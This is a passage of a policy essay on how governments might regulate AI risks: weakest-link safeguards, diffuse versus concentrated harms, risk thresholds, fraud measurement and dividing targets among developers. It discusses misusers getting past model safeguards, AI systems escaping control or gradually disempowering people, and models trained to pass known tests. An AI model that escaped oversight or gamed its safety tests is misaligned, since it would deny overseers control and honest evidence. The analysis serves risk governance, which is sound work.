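Here *s* is the strength of one developer's safeguards, and *S* is the protection the country gets. Suppose a skilled misuser needs 400, 300, 250, 200 and 10 hours to get past the safeguards of five equally capable models. The misuser picks the last one, so *S* is 10 hours. Raising the strongest safeguards from 400 hours to 800 would leave *S* at 10 hours, but raising the weakest from 10 to 200 would increase *S* twentyfold. This kind of risk calls for a uniform minimum. An average would be misleading, and a developer with strong safeguards should not be able to sell its surplus to one with weak safeguards.

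Hirshleifer found that communities undersupply a public good less severely under a weakest-link rule than under summation. If each person is responsible for one link of a chain, nobody else's effort can replace theirs, which leaves less room to free ride. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed this prediction in experiments, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*.

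His optimism may not carry over to AI developers. In Varian's model, the reliability of a weakest-link system depends on the participant with the least to gain relative to cost. That could easily be a developer that loses customers when its model refuses requests and bears little of the harm when the model complies. Varian also finds that weakest-link systems become less reliable as more participants with different costs join, so a legal minimum becomes more important as the market grows.

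Varian concludes that charging people for failures regardless of how careful they were does not generally work when safety depends on the least careful party. The law has to define a level of due care instead and penalise those who fall below it. He adds that a due-care standard can also produce the right effort when safety depends on everyone's combined effort. A regulator that can't tell which case it faces is therefore safer with a minimum standard than with a price alone, provided it can work out the right level of care for each firm. A single level for all firms would give up some of the savings that a price offers.

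Real risks are often partly diffuse and partly concentrated. In the earlier fraud example, five developers each received 10 million criminal requests and fulfilled 1 per cent of them, for a total of 500,000. Suppose four of them cut their rate to 0.1 per cent and the fifth stays at 1 per cent. If criminals keep using the same models, the total falls to 140,000. If half of the criminals using the other four models switch to the fifth, the total falls only to 320,000, and half of the improvement is lost. Fraud still adds up across developers, but the least protected model attracts more of it, so a national limit on the total works better if each developer must also meet a minimum standard.

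### Catastrophes that build up slowly

Some researchers think that even a catastrophic risk could be diffuse, building up from many sources. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. On the decisive route, an abrupt event causes the catastrophe, typically when an AI system far more capable than people pursues the wrong goal. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

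Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated videos have made public debate almost impossible, and mass surveillance has eroded trust in government. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, distrust hinders efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

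Kasirzadeh argues that decisive and accumulative risks need different institutions. Decisive risks call for central controls similar to those on nuclear weapons. Accumulative risks call for a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for threats to the whole banking system. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) criticises the first version of a safety policy by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. That version, since replaced, counted only devastation "directly caused by an AI model". Kasirzadeh points out that several models could each stay below a catastrophic threshold but exceed it together. Limits on individual developers would not catch this unless somebody also monitored the combined risk.

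Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of Covid-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic is good evidence that damage can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that the world could not recover. She answers a second objection, that nobody could track so many small effects, by arguing that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. However, she leaves others to work out how to set critical thresholds. Without a threshold, a government can watch an indicator but has no obvious level at which to act.

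Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow catastrophe that needs no triggering attack. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
2. AI systems that do the work better or more cheaply remove that need. Firms and states that keep humans in charge lose out to those that don't.
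3. People then have less influence, and the systems drift away from what they want.
4. Losses in one area weaken the others. A company that profits from replacing workers, for instance, can use its wealth to lobby against rules that would protect them.
5. Eventually people may be unable to influence their future, or even to meet basic needs.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen even if every AI system did what its operator asked. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly argues that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, is not a complete solution to risks that arise across society. If that is right, no test of a single model could detect the problem. Kulveit and colleagues propose national measures instead, such as the share of the economy that goes to AI and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

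The essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* disputes several of these steps, arguing that people would still own capital after their wages disappeared and that governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. It argues that a small group of owners and officials would more likely hold most of the power, which is bad but different from everyone losing it. The essay also questions whether handing decisions to well-aligned AI would be harmful. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both include only feedback that makes matters worse. People have historically organised against technologies they feared, so he expects resistance and conflict to change the course of events.

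For a designer, the main question is whether society could correct the drift in time. According to *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI to help them. Kulveit and colleagues argue, in effect, that people would be losing the means to respond, because a state that no longer depends on its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them. Neither side has much direct evidence, since no society has yet gone through such a change. A government can start measuring human influence now at modest cost, while it still has the power to act on the results. Strict limits on each developer would be harder to justify on this argument alone, because no single developer would cause the harm.

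### Sorting six AI risks

| Risk | How contributions combine | Can the government correct it in time? | Could one developer cause it alone? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | A sum, with some weakest-link effects | Usually | No | Diffuse |
| Persuasion | A sum across many conversations | Sometimes | Only with a dominant product | Mostly diffuse |
| Job loss | A sum of employers' decisions | Partly | No | Diffuse |
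| Cyberattack | A sum for ordinary crime; a single failure or weakest link for a major attack | Yes for ordinary crime; no for a major attack | No for ordinary crime; possibly for a major attack | Split in two |
| Help with biological weapons | Weakest link or a single failure | No | Yes | Concentrated |
| Loss of control | A single failure if sudden; many contributions if gradual | No if sudden; disputed if gradual | Yes if sudden; no if gradual | Split in two |

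Fraud is the easiest risk to classify, and it is diffuse. Each loss is small compared with the total, victims report many of their losses, and the country can survive a bad year while it improves the rules.

The effects of persuasion also tend to accumulate. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that repeated reassurance and selective exposure could gradually weaken people's independent judgement "without a single clearly harmful event". It presents these as mechanisms to investigate and doesn't assume that frequent AI use is harmful. A government would need to follow users over months or years, because no single conversation would reveal the effect. During an election, however, the risk can become concentrated. If most voters used one chatbot and it favoured one candidate, its developer alone might swing a close result, and a study published a year later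 would be too late to prevent it.

Developers supply the technology that could cause job loss, but thousands of employers decide whether to replace their staff. Governments already count employment and wages. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American national income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, so a sustained fall would stand out. Reversing it would be harder, because firms may stop training people for work they expect to automate. Duties on developers would have limited effect. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) finds that society would have to manage much of the risk downstream, through how it adopts AI and provides for people's needs. A national target for employment might be sensible, but most of the resulting duties would fall on employers and the state.

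Help with biological weapons is a concentrated risk because an attacker needs only one model that gives useful help, and will look for the one with the weakest safeguards. The attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill, but one developer's failure could make an attack possible. A contagious agent might spread widely before anyone knew its source, let alone which model had contributed. An annual count of attacks would probably stay at zero until a serious attack occurred, so the government has to set limits in advance.

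Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop AI systems acting against their interests. It could be sudden and irreversible if even one powerful system escaped its developer's control, so every developer of such systems would need a limit. Gradual loss of control is closer to the disempowerment argument. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes it as caused by many agents, with no single defining event. Limits on each developer would reduce the risk of sudden loss of control but might do little about gradual loss.

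### Cyberattack, the hard case

Cyberattacks pose both diffuse and concentrated risks. Criminals steal passwords, lock companies out of their files for ransom and empty bank accounts. The losses add up over a year, and a government can track them much as it tracks fraud. An attack that shut down a national power grid could do more damage in a day than ordinary cybercrime does in years, and one model with weak safeguards might be enough to make it possible.

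A single national target for yearly losses would hide the risk of a rare but much larger loss. Suppose ordinary cybercrime costs a country £2 billion every year, and a major attack costing £100 billion has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. The average yearly loss is £2 billion plus 1 per cent of £100 billion, or £3 billion. But in 99 years out of 100, the recorded loss is £2 billion. A government with a cap of £2.5 billion would almost always appear to be meeting it, even though the average loss is above the cap.

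Now suppose a new model doubles the yearly chance of a major attack to 2 per cent. The average loss rises to £4 billion, but an ordinary year looks the same. Even twenty years without a major attack would hardly help to show which figure was right, because the probability of such a run is about 82 per cent if the yearly chance is 1 per cent and about 67 per cent if it is 2 per cent.

The government should regulate ordinary cybercrime and major attacks as separate outcomes. For ordinary cybercrime, it can set a target for annual losses, add a minimum standard to stop criminals moving to the model with the weakest safeguards, and tighten the rules if losses rise. For major attacks, it needs limits that apply to every developer before release. It also has to define the boundary between the two, for example by classing an attack as major if it cuts off an essential service to a million people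 for more than a day. Any such threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, but setting one is better than combining both kinds of harm in a single figure.

The two outcomes remain connected. A model that can find flaws in a shop's website may also find them in a power station's software, so the same safeguards often protect against both. Small crimes can also make a large attack possible. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, hackers take over household devices and form networks powerful enough to attack a power grid. The number of hijacked devices could therefore be a useful early indicator of such an attack, even though each one does little damage.

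Attackers might also combine several models. Kasirzadeh notes that this could produce harmful results even when each model has been judged safe on its own. No single developer would then have failed in the ordinary sense, so regulators would have to test a new model together with the tools that attackers already have.

Strict limits also hinder defenders, who use the same skills to find and repair flaws. This kind of defense follows Hirshleifer's best-shot rule, under which the community benefits from the single best effort, whoever makes it. AI Impacts (2016) gives the example of deflecting an asteroid, which only one country or coalition needs to do. Similarly, one excellent tool for repairing software could protect a whole country. Hirshleifer found that people undersupply this kind of good even more severely than goods that depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, which is a reason for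 governments to fund such tools and give trusted defenders access to capable models.

### Whether the difference is only one of degree

A critic could reasonably say that all these risks lie on a single scale. When independent risks are small, the probability of at least one failure is almost the sum of the individual probabilities. Five risks of 0.1 per cent add up to 0.5 per cent, compared with an exact figure of 0.499 per cent. A government could in principle cap the total probability, divide it among developers and even let them trade their allowances. Market share also matters, because a developer with 90 per cent of all users would account for nearly all the fraud in the national total.

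Accumulated harm can also make a single failure more dangerous. In simplified form:

chance of catastrophe = chance of a major attack × chance that society can't recover from it

Suppose the yearly chance of an attack is 1 per cent, and the chance that society can't recover from one is 2 per cent. The yearly chance of catastrophe is then 0.02 per cent. If years of job losses and distrust raise the chance of no recovery to 20 per cent, the yearly chance of catastrophe rises tenfold, to 0.2 per cent, even though no developer has become more careless. A regulator setting limits for a concentrated risk therefore has to consider the diffuse harms that make recovery less likely.

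The facts vary by degree, as the critic says, but a small difference in them can change which design is better. Instruments in a chimney can measure tons of sulphur dioxide, but a developer's 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe can only be estimated. If the estimate is ten times too low, the first evidence of the error may be the catastrophe itself. The weakest-link rule also creates a sharp break, because extra effort by the strongest developers adds no protection. Timing matters in a similar way, since a correction that arrives just after the harm becomes irreversible is much less useful than one that arrives just before.

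Some risks will be hard to classify as diffuse or concentrated. A government that treats a diffuse risk as concentrated may delay useful products and make developers spend heavily on safeguards that achieve little, but it can see these effects and relax the rules. If it treats a concentrated risk as diffuse, it may learn of the mistake only when it is too late to correct. When nobody can tell whether a warning would come in time, it is safer to start with limits on each developer and loosen them as evidence accumulates.

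## Choosing the outcome to regulate and setting its level

After classifying a risk, a government has to define the outcome it wants precisely enough to check whether the country achieved it. Officials can count the harm from a diffuse risk such as fraud after it happens, but for a concentrated risk such as a biological attack, they have to set a limit on the estimated probability of an attack.

### Defining the outcome

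The unit of measurement affects which harms get attention. Investment fraud accounts for 7 per cent of the online crime complaints in the US Federal Bureau of Investigation's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) but 41 per cent of the money lost. Phishing and spoofing, in which criminals pose as a trusted sender, account for 19 per cent of complaints but only 1 per cent of the money. Police with a target for total losses would concentrate on investment fraud, while a target for the number of victims would push them towards phishing. A total can also hide who suffers. People aged 60 and over filed a fifth of the complaints but lost more than a third of the money.

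The scope of a limit affects how strict it should be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American rocket launches. Regulators once limited the risks from explosive debris, toxic gas and blast to 30 in a million each. They later adopted a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the 90 in a million that the separate limits added up to. A government that sets separate limits for several AI risks also needs to check what they add up to.

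The scope also includes a period and a place. Aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues suggest 12 months may suit AI companies, but point out that a one-year limit would miss the harm if a terrorist group needed several years to develop a biological weapon. They also think limits on developers may have to cover harm worldwide, because the companies serve customers everywhere. A national outcome standard covers only harm inside one country.

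The government must then decide which causes of harm to count. One test, borrowed from law, is whether the harm would have happened without the AI model. Koessler and colleagues suggest that limits on developers could cover only direct effects, such as attacks by people who misuse a model, and exclude jobs lost to AI. That may be fair to developers, but a government worried about employment would want to include those job losses in its national figure.

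A target also needs a baseline. Britain's fraud target was a 10 per cent cut from the 2019 level. If victims report the same share of their losses in both years, officials can measure a percentage cut without knowing the true total, which they would need for a fixed ceiling in pounds. Baselines are more contentious for a single new model, because developers disagree about what to compare it with.

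Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should set acceptable levels of risk, because they have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives when the harm falls on other people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that in aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than manufacturers, decides how often catastrophic accidents are acceptable. Experts can estimate a risk, but how much of it to accept is a political question. It would also be sensible for an independent statistics office to compile the results, because a department that assesses its own performance can improve its score by narrowing a definition.

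### What official fraud figures miss

In April 2026 the FBI published its first annual figures on crime involving AI. In 2025 it received 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of $893 million. That was 4.3 per cent of the $20.9 billion in reported losses from all online crime. The average loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. AI may make scams more lucrative, or victims who lose a lot may look harder at how the criminals did it and so be more likely to report that AI was involved.

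Victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, only $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud had a confirmed link to AI, and the FBI warned that its count might be too low. The figure could also be too high, because it includes the whole loss in each case, even if the same criminals would have succeeded with a message they wrote themselves. Even a victim who recognises a cloned voice can't tell which company's model produced it.

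Most fraud may never reach the police. The figure in the title of TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) is about seven times the FBI's total, and Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) mentions estimates of more than $500 billion a year. These estimates may not cover the same crimes, but a range this wide would make it very hard to tell whether a country had kept its losses under a ceiling.

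Changes in reporting can also look like changes in crime. Reported losses rose from about $10 billion to more than $20 billion in three years, and an FBI agent told WMAR's *You’re on a hit list* that some of the increase "may be new reporting". If true losses stayed at $100 billion while the share reported rose from 10 to 15 per cent, the official figure would rise by half, and a government that had made reporting easier would seem to be failing.

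Loss figures can be incomplete even for reported cases. The FBI recorded only $32 million in losses from ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until it pays a ransom. That figure normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of outside repairs. It also excludes attacks that victims reported directly to an FBI field office, and some organisations don't report a loss amount at all. A hospital that refused to pay but closed for a week might add nothing to the total.

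A government can fix some of these problems. It can survey a random sample of the public, which would pick up victims who never complain to the police. To estimate the share of fraud that involves AI, investigators could examine 1,000 fraud cases chosen at random. If they found AI in 300, the true share would probably be between 27 and 33 per cent, provided they could recognise its use reliably. Or the target could cover all fraud, as Britain's did. The government would then not have to determine AI's role, but it would be harder to work out how much of the reduction developers should deliver.

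### Other things a government could measure

Incident databases record individual cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. The best known are the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Ziosi and colleagues note that reporting to these databases is voluntary and that their records are hard to combine. A rise in recorded incidents may reflect more harm or only more interest from journalists.

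Attack success is the share of attempts to misuse a model that get past its safeguards. A regulator can measure it within days and knows exactly which model it is testing. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition in which participants made more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. But a successful attack in a test shows only that the model broke its rules, and any harm depends on what the attacker can do with the answer.

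Experts can estimate the probability of any event, including one that has never happened, so their estimates are the only measure here that covers catastrophes directly. These estimates are also the hardest measure to check. Ziosi and colleagues find little research on when to use such estimates for frontier AI and how far to trust them.

The clearest examples of numerical national targets for AI concern adoption. China's State Council, in its *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), calls for new-generation smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users) to exceed 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Adoption figures can help to interpret a measure of harm, but they do not measure harm themselves. If fraud losses rise by 20 per cent while the number of AI users doubles, losses per user fall by 40 per cent, even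 though the country loses more money overall.

| Measure | What it covers | Delay | Link to AI | How people could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported losses | Money lost by victims who come forward | Up to a year or more | Weak, because victims often can't tell | Narrow the definition or make reporting harder |
| Incident counts | Cases that someone notices and records | Days to months | Fairly strong | Keep incidents quiet |
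| Attack success | Whether safeguards hold, not whether harm follows | Days | Exact for the model under test | Train the model to pass a known test |
| Expert estimates | Any risk, including unprecedented ones | Weeks | Depends on the question | Pick experts with convenient views |
| Adoption rates | Use of AI, not harm | Months | Strong | Count trivial uses |

For fraud, the best national measure is probably total losses, with a regular survey to correct for cases that victims don't report. Attack success is too narrow to be the national target, but officials can use it to spot trouble months before the losses appear, and a developer can control it.

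### Why counting fails for rare catastrophes

A country can go a long time without a catastrophe and still face a high risk of one. Suppose catastrophes happen independently at an average rate of *λ* a year. The chance of seeing none in *n* years is

*P*(none) = *e*^(−*λn*)

To rule out a rate with 95 per cent confidence, an observer needs a record that would have had a chance of only 5 per cent if that rate were true. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives *λn* ≈ 3, so the highest rate that fits the record is

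*λ* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Ten years without a catastrophe are compatible with a rate of about 0.3 a year, or roughly one every three years. To confirm a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, a country would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

Other industries collect experience faster because they run many similar machines. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulate 3 million flight-hours annually. But American regulators want failures that would prevent a safe landing to happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours, and this fleet would need a thousand years to confirm that rate by counting failures. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and they replace their models so often that a safe record with last year's models may be little evidence that this year's are safe.

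Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so they provide evidence sooner. If one near miss in 100 turned into a catastrophe, 30 years without a near miss would be enough to support a rate of 1 in 1,000. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm for this reason. But until a catastrophe has happened, the figure of one in 100 can only come from a model of how one might unfold.

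### Risk models and two kinds of threshold

A risk model breaks a catastrophe into steps and estimates the probability of each. Nuclear engineers work backwards from an accident to its possible causes and forwards from a fault to its possible consequences. For AI, Ziosi and colleagues describe a method by Murray and colleagues that divides representative attacks into steps and estimates how often each step would succeed without AI. It then uses an AI model's test results to estimate how much AI changes those rates. Researchers have applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

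A simple invented example concerns a major attack on a power grid:

*P* ≈ *g* × *a* × *b* × *c*

Here *g* is the number of capable groups that try each year, *a* is the chance that a group gets into the power company's network, *b* is the chance that it then reaches the control systems, and *c* is the chance that it then causes a long blackout. With 10 groups and chances of 20, 10 and 5 per cent, the yearly probability is about 1 per cent. If a new AI model raises *b* from 10 to 20 per cent, the yearly probability doubles to about 2 per cent. The model might also increase *g* by reducing the skill and time an attack requires.

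A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. In this example, the government might decide that the yearly chance of such a blackout must stay below 1.5 per cent. It can set this limit without knowing how any AI model works. For a concentrated risk, the threshold can serve as the national outcome standard.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers predetermined safeguards. If nothing else changes, the risk stays below 1.5 per cent as long as *b* stays below 15 per cent. Experts would therefore identify the test result at which a model could raise *b* to 15 per cent. A developer whose model reached that result would have to add safeguards before releasing it. Developers can measure a model's test results, but they cannot observe the national probability of a blackout.

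Laws use compute thresholds, which are set amounts of computing power, to define frontier models. Koessler and colleagues consider these thresholds a rough guide to risk, so they think regulators should use them only to identify which models deserve a closer look.

The capability threshold in the example is only as accurate as the risk model behind it. If 30 groups attack each year instead of 10, a *b* of 15 per cent gives a 4.5 per cent chance of a blackout, three times the government's limit, but the developer's test results would be the same. Ziosi and colleagues make a similar criticism of developers' current practice. They find that capability thresholds mostly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect outside conditions that affect its likelihood, such as who might attack. They also find these thresholds poorly suited to risks that performance tests don't reveal, such as violations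 of fundamental rights.

### Whether risk thresholds are usable yet

Koessler and colleagues' main argument for risk thresholds is that they limit what society cares about, whereas a capability threshold may restrict an ability that turns out to be harmless. Regulators can also set risk thresholds for different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and so notice if they are accepting far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone would allow this comparison, but a threshold also commits the developer to act on the estimate.

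Setting a numerical limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk remains in a finished product is acceptable, which it otherwise has strong reasons to do. A risk threshold, like a performance-based duty, lets the developer choose its safeguards, but the regulator has to check developers' risk estimates case by case.

The main difficulty is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and researchers understand little about why AI systems fail. Neither companies nor governments could estimate the risk in the power-grid example on their own, because companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have the intelligence on possible attackers and weak points in national infrastructure.

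Developers could also exploit the uncertainty to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and asking different people to estimate each step of an attack, so that nobody can easily aim for a convenient total. This would help against deliberate manipulation, but not if the assessors are all too optimistic. In the power-grid example, if the estimate for each of the three steps is half the true figure, the final estimate is one-eighth of what it should be.

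Another objection is that developers can't foresee or answer for every use of a general-purpose model. Koessler and colleagues accept this, but reply that the law faces the same problem in assigning liability for injuries, and handles it by defining which consequences count. They think risk thresholds are most justified where a single event could cause great harm and no other company stands between the developer and the damage, conditions that nearly match the definition of a concentrated risk.

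They conclude that governments and companies should define risk thresholds now and use them to help choose capability thresholds, which should be the main basis for decisions about particular models. Neither kind of threshold should settle a decision automatically until estimates improve.

Developers have followed only part of this advice. Ziosi and colleagues report in 2026 that developers still rely on capability thresholds and apply them differently. Some companies say a model that crosses a threshold should not be released, while others add a set of safeguards. Many leave out the safety margin that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for. The margin is meant to cover problems such as tests that underestimate a model or users who get round its safeguards. Developers also tend to judge each risk separately, and it remains unclear how to decide whether a model's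 total risk is acceptable.

### Three ways to set the level

A government can set the level that protects people regardless of cost, as the Clean Air Act requires for outdoor air. This approach has some appeal for AI because developers know much more than regulators about what safeguards cost and could exaggerate those costs. It also suits harms so severe that few people would accept them in exchange for a better product. It works poorly for fraud because, as with soot, any amount does harm, and a target of zero losses would be impossible to meet. Koessler and colleagues hold that regulators should always consider benefits when they define a threshold, even if companies are not allowed to invoke those benefits once the threshold applies.

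A government can avoid setting impossible targets by weighing benefits against risk. Suppose a country loses £1 billion a year to AI-enabled fraud. Better safeguards could cut this to £800 million at a cost of £50 million, and to £600 million for a further £150 million. Cutting it to £500 million would cost another £130 million but save only £100 million, so the government would set its ceiling at £600 million. This method makes the trade-off explicit, and officials can revise the ceiling as safeguards become cheaper.

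Cost-benefit analysis is much less useful for catastrophes. Suppose an AI model brings benefits of £5 billion a year but might cause a disaster costing £1 trillion. The benefits outweigh the expected loss if the yearly chance of disaster is below 0.5 per cent. If experts' estimates run from 0.01 to 1 per cent, the expected loss is anywhere from £100 million to £10 billion, so the calculation can't settle whether the benefits are greater. Ziosi and colleagues consider the method poorly suited to decisions with this much uncertainty. Benefits are also hard to measure. Maritime regulators used airlines' revenue to estimate how much benefit justifies a given risk of death, but Koessler and colleagues point out that a company's revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery.

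Most regulators have avoided the calculation by copying limits from other industries or countries. Many therefore accept the same yearly risk of death for an individual, 1 in a million. They agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the yearly probability they accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, so a government could find a precedent for almost any level it preferred.

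Tolerability bands combine a fixed limit with some weighing of costs. Koessler and colleagues cite the British nuclear industry, where a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable and a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the operator typically has to reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. British regulators call this making the risk "as low as reasonably practicable".

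Suppose 10,000 people live near a plant and each faces a yearly risk of death of 1 in 50,000. A new safety system would halve the risk, preventing one death every ten years on average. If the government values preventing a death at £2 million, the system is worth £200,000 a year. The operator would probably have to install it if it cost £300,000 a year, which is not grossly out of proportion to the benefit, but not if it cost £5 million a year.

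Bands give people a minimum level of protection that no commercial benefit can override, and they still require companies that have met it to reduce risk further where reasonably practicable. They also let a regulator act on a rough estimate, since it only has to know which band a risk falls into. Critics find "reasonably practicable" vague and say it can discourage innovation.

However, the British nuclear figures would be a bad choice for AI because they limit the risk to people who live near one plant, whereas a widely used AI model could affect everybody. In a country of 70 million people, an annual risk of death of 1 in 10,000 for each person means 7,000 expected deaths a year, and even 1 in 1,000,000 means 70.

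Limits on individual risk also fail to distinguish a steady harm from a catastrophe. In a country of 70 million people, each person faces the same yearly risk, 1 in a million, whether 70 people die every year in unrelated accidents or a single event has a 1 in a million chance each year of killing everyone. Regulators therefore often add a separate limit for accidents that kill many people. The Dutch nuclear limit becomes a hundred times stricter each time the number of deaths rises tenfold, from 1 in 100,000 a year for 10 deaths to 1 in a billion for 1,000. Extended to a million deaths, the same rule would give 1 in a quadrillion, and no developer could demonstrate a probability that low. A government would need a less steep rule for AI catastrophes, or would have to accept that its limit was mainly symbolic.

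### The objection about false precision

A critic might object that figures such as 1 in 1,000,000 make guesses look like measurements. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and seem more precise than they are, particularly when officials use them to compare very different risks or allocate resources. A developer could report a yearly risk of 0.08 per cent against a limit of 0.1 per cent and appear safe, even if the true figure could easily be ten times higher.

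A limit of 0.1 per cent is a decision about how much risk to accept, not an estimate of the risk, so it can be exact even when nobody can measure the risk well. Replacing it with a word such as "low" would not remove the uncertainty. Two officials could agree that a risk was low while one meant 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 100,000. Stating the limit as a number would at least expose their disagreement. As Koessler and colleagues observe, companies already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, whether or not they write it down.

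The critic has a point about the estimate, so the government should decide in advance how to handle a wide range. Suppose three assessors put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per cent, and the limit is 0.2 per cent. The middle estimate is below the limit, but the average, 0.37 per cent, is above it. If the developer can choose afterwards which of these two figures to use, the limit will barely constrain it. A cautious rule would compare the highest credible estimate with the limit. One unusually pessimistic assessor could then block a useful model, but developers would also have a reason to fund research that narrows the range.

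## Dividing a national target for diffuse harm among developers

Once a government sets a ceiling on a diffuse harm such as AI-enabled fraud, it has to decide how much of that harm each developer may cause. American states face the same choice when they divide a river's pollution budget among polluters. EPA's *Allocations*, a guide to those budgets, allows states to use any reasonable method and mentions a manual that lists 19.

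### From the target to the developers' total

A hypothetical country loses 16 units a year to AI-enabled fraud, where one unit is £100 million, and wants to bring the total down to 10. Its officials take four steps:

1. They estimate how much fraud comes from each source. Developers A and B account for 5 units each and developer C for 2. The other 4 come from sources the law doesn't cover, such as modified copies of open-weight models.
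2. They subtract the uncovered 4 from the target of 10, which leaves 6.
3. They keep 1 unit as a margin of safety, which leaves 5.
4. They divide those 5 units among the three developers.

A, B and C now cause 12 units, so together they have to cut 7, or 58 per cent, while the national total has to fall by only 38 per cent. The developers must cut by a larger percentage because officials expect no reduction from the uncovered sources and have set aside a margin. If uncovered sources caused 9 units, officials would have no units left to divide among the developers.

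The first step is the hardest. Investigators who sample fraud cases to find AI's overall share could also use seized devices and account records to identify the models involved. If they traced 100 of 320 AI-enabled cases to A's model, A's share would be 31 per cent, or 5 units, provided the losses per case were similar. But sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 4.2 to 5.8. Officials could compare this with a second estimate, the number of fraudulent requests A's model fulfils multiplied by the average loss. If the two estimates are far apart, a margin of 1 is too small.

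Developers also need their shares stated in terms they can measure, since A can't observe how much money criminals steal with its help. If the average fulfilled fraudulent request leads to a loss of £1,000, one unit equals 100,000 such requests, and the regulator can set the limit as a number of requests. A would have to estimate its number by reviewing a random sample of conversations and scaling up the result, because it would have refused any requests it recognised as fraud. Unlike a limit on the percentage of fraudulent requests a model fulfils, this limit doesn't allow more harm when more criminals use the model.

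### Equal percentages or the lowest cost

The simplest division requires the same 58 per cent cut from every developer. It is rarely the cheapest, because some developers can prevent fraud at lower cost than others.

Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the number of units that A, B and C cut, and measure costs in multiples of £25 million. The marginal cost, the cost of preventing a little more fraud, is 2*a* for A, *b* for B and 4*c* for C, so further cuts cost each developer more. Adding up the marginal costs gives total costs of *a*² for A, *b*²/2 for B and 2*c*² for C.

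The total cost is lowest when all three marginal costs are equal. If they differed, a developer with a high marginal cost could cut a little less and one with a low marginal cost could cut that much more, which would lower the total. Setting 2*a* = *b* = 4*c*, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 7, gives cuts of 2, 4 and 1.

| Developer | Fraud now | Equal percentage: cut | Equal percentage: cost | Least cost: cut | Least cost: cost |
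|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2.9 | 8.5 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 2 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 7 | 15.5 | 7 | 14 |

The saving here is about 10 per cent, but it can be much larger. *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment* (Baumol and Oates, 1971) cites a water-quality case in which a uniform charge would have cost about half as much as direct controls.

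To assign the least-cost shares itself, the government would need to know each developer's costs, and developers have a reason to exaggerate them. If A convinced officials that its marginal cost was 4*a*, they would ask it to cut only about 1.2 units. A's true cost would fall from 4 to 1.4, but B and C would have to cut more, and the total cost would rise to about 15.

B could also complain that it causes no more fraud than A but has to cut twice as much, at twice the cost. EPA's guide suggests weighing cost against fairness, including each source's contribution, what small sources can afford and what each has already done. Past effort is particularly relevant for AI. Asking B for more is fair if A's further cuts are expensive because A has already made the easy ones. But B may be better at preventing fraud, and the division would then penalize it for that.

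### Fixed shares, tradable permits and levies

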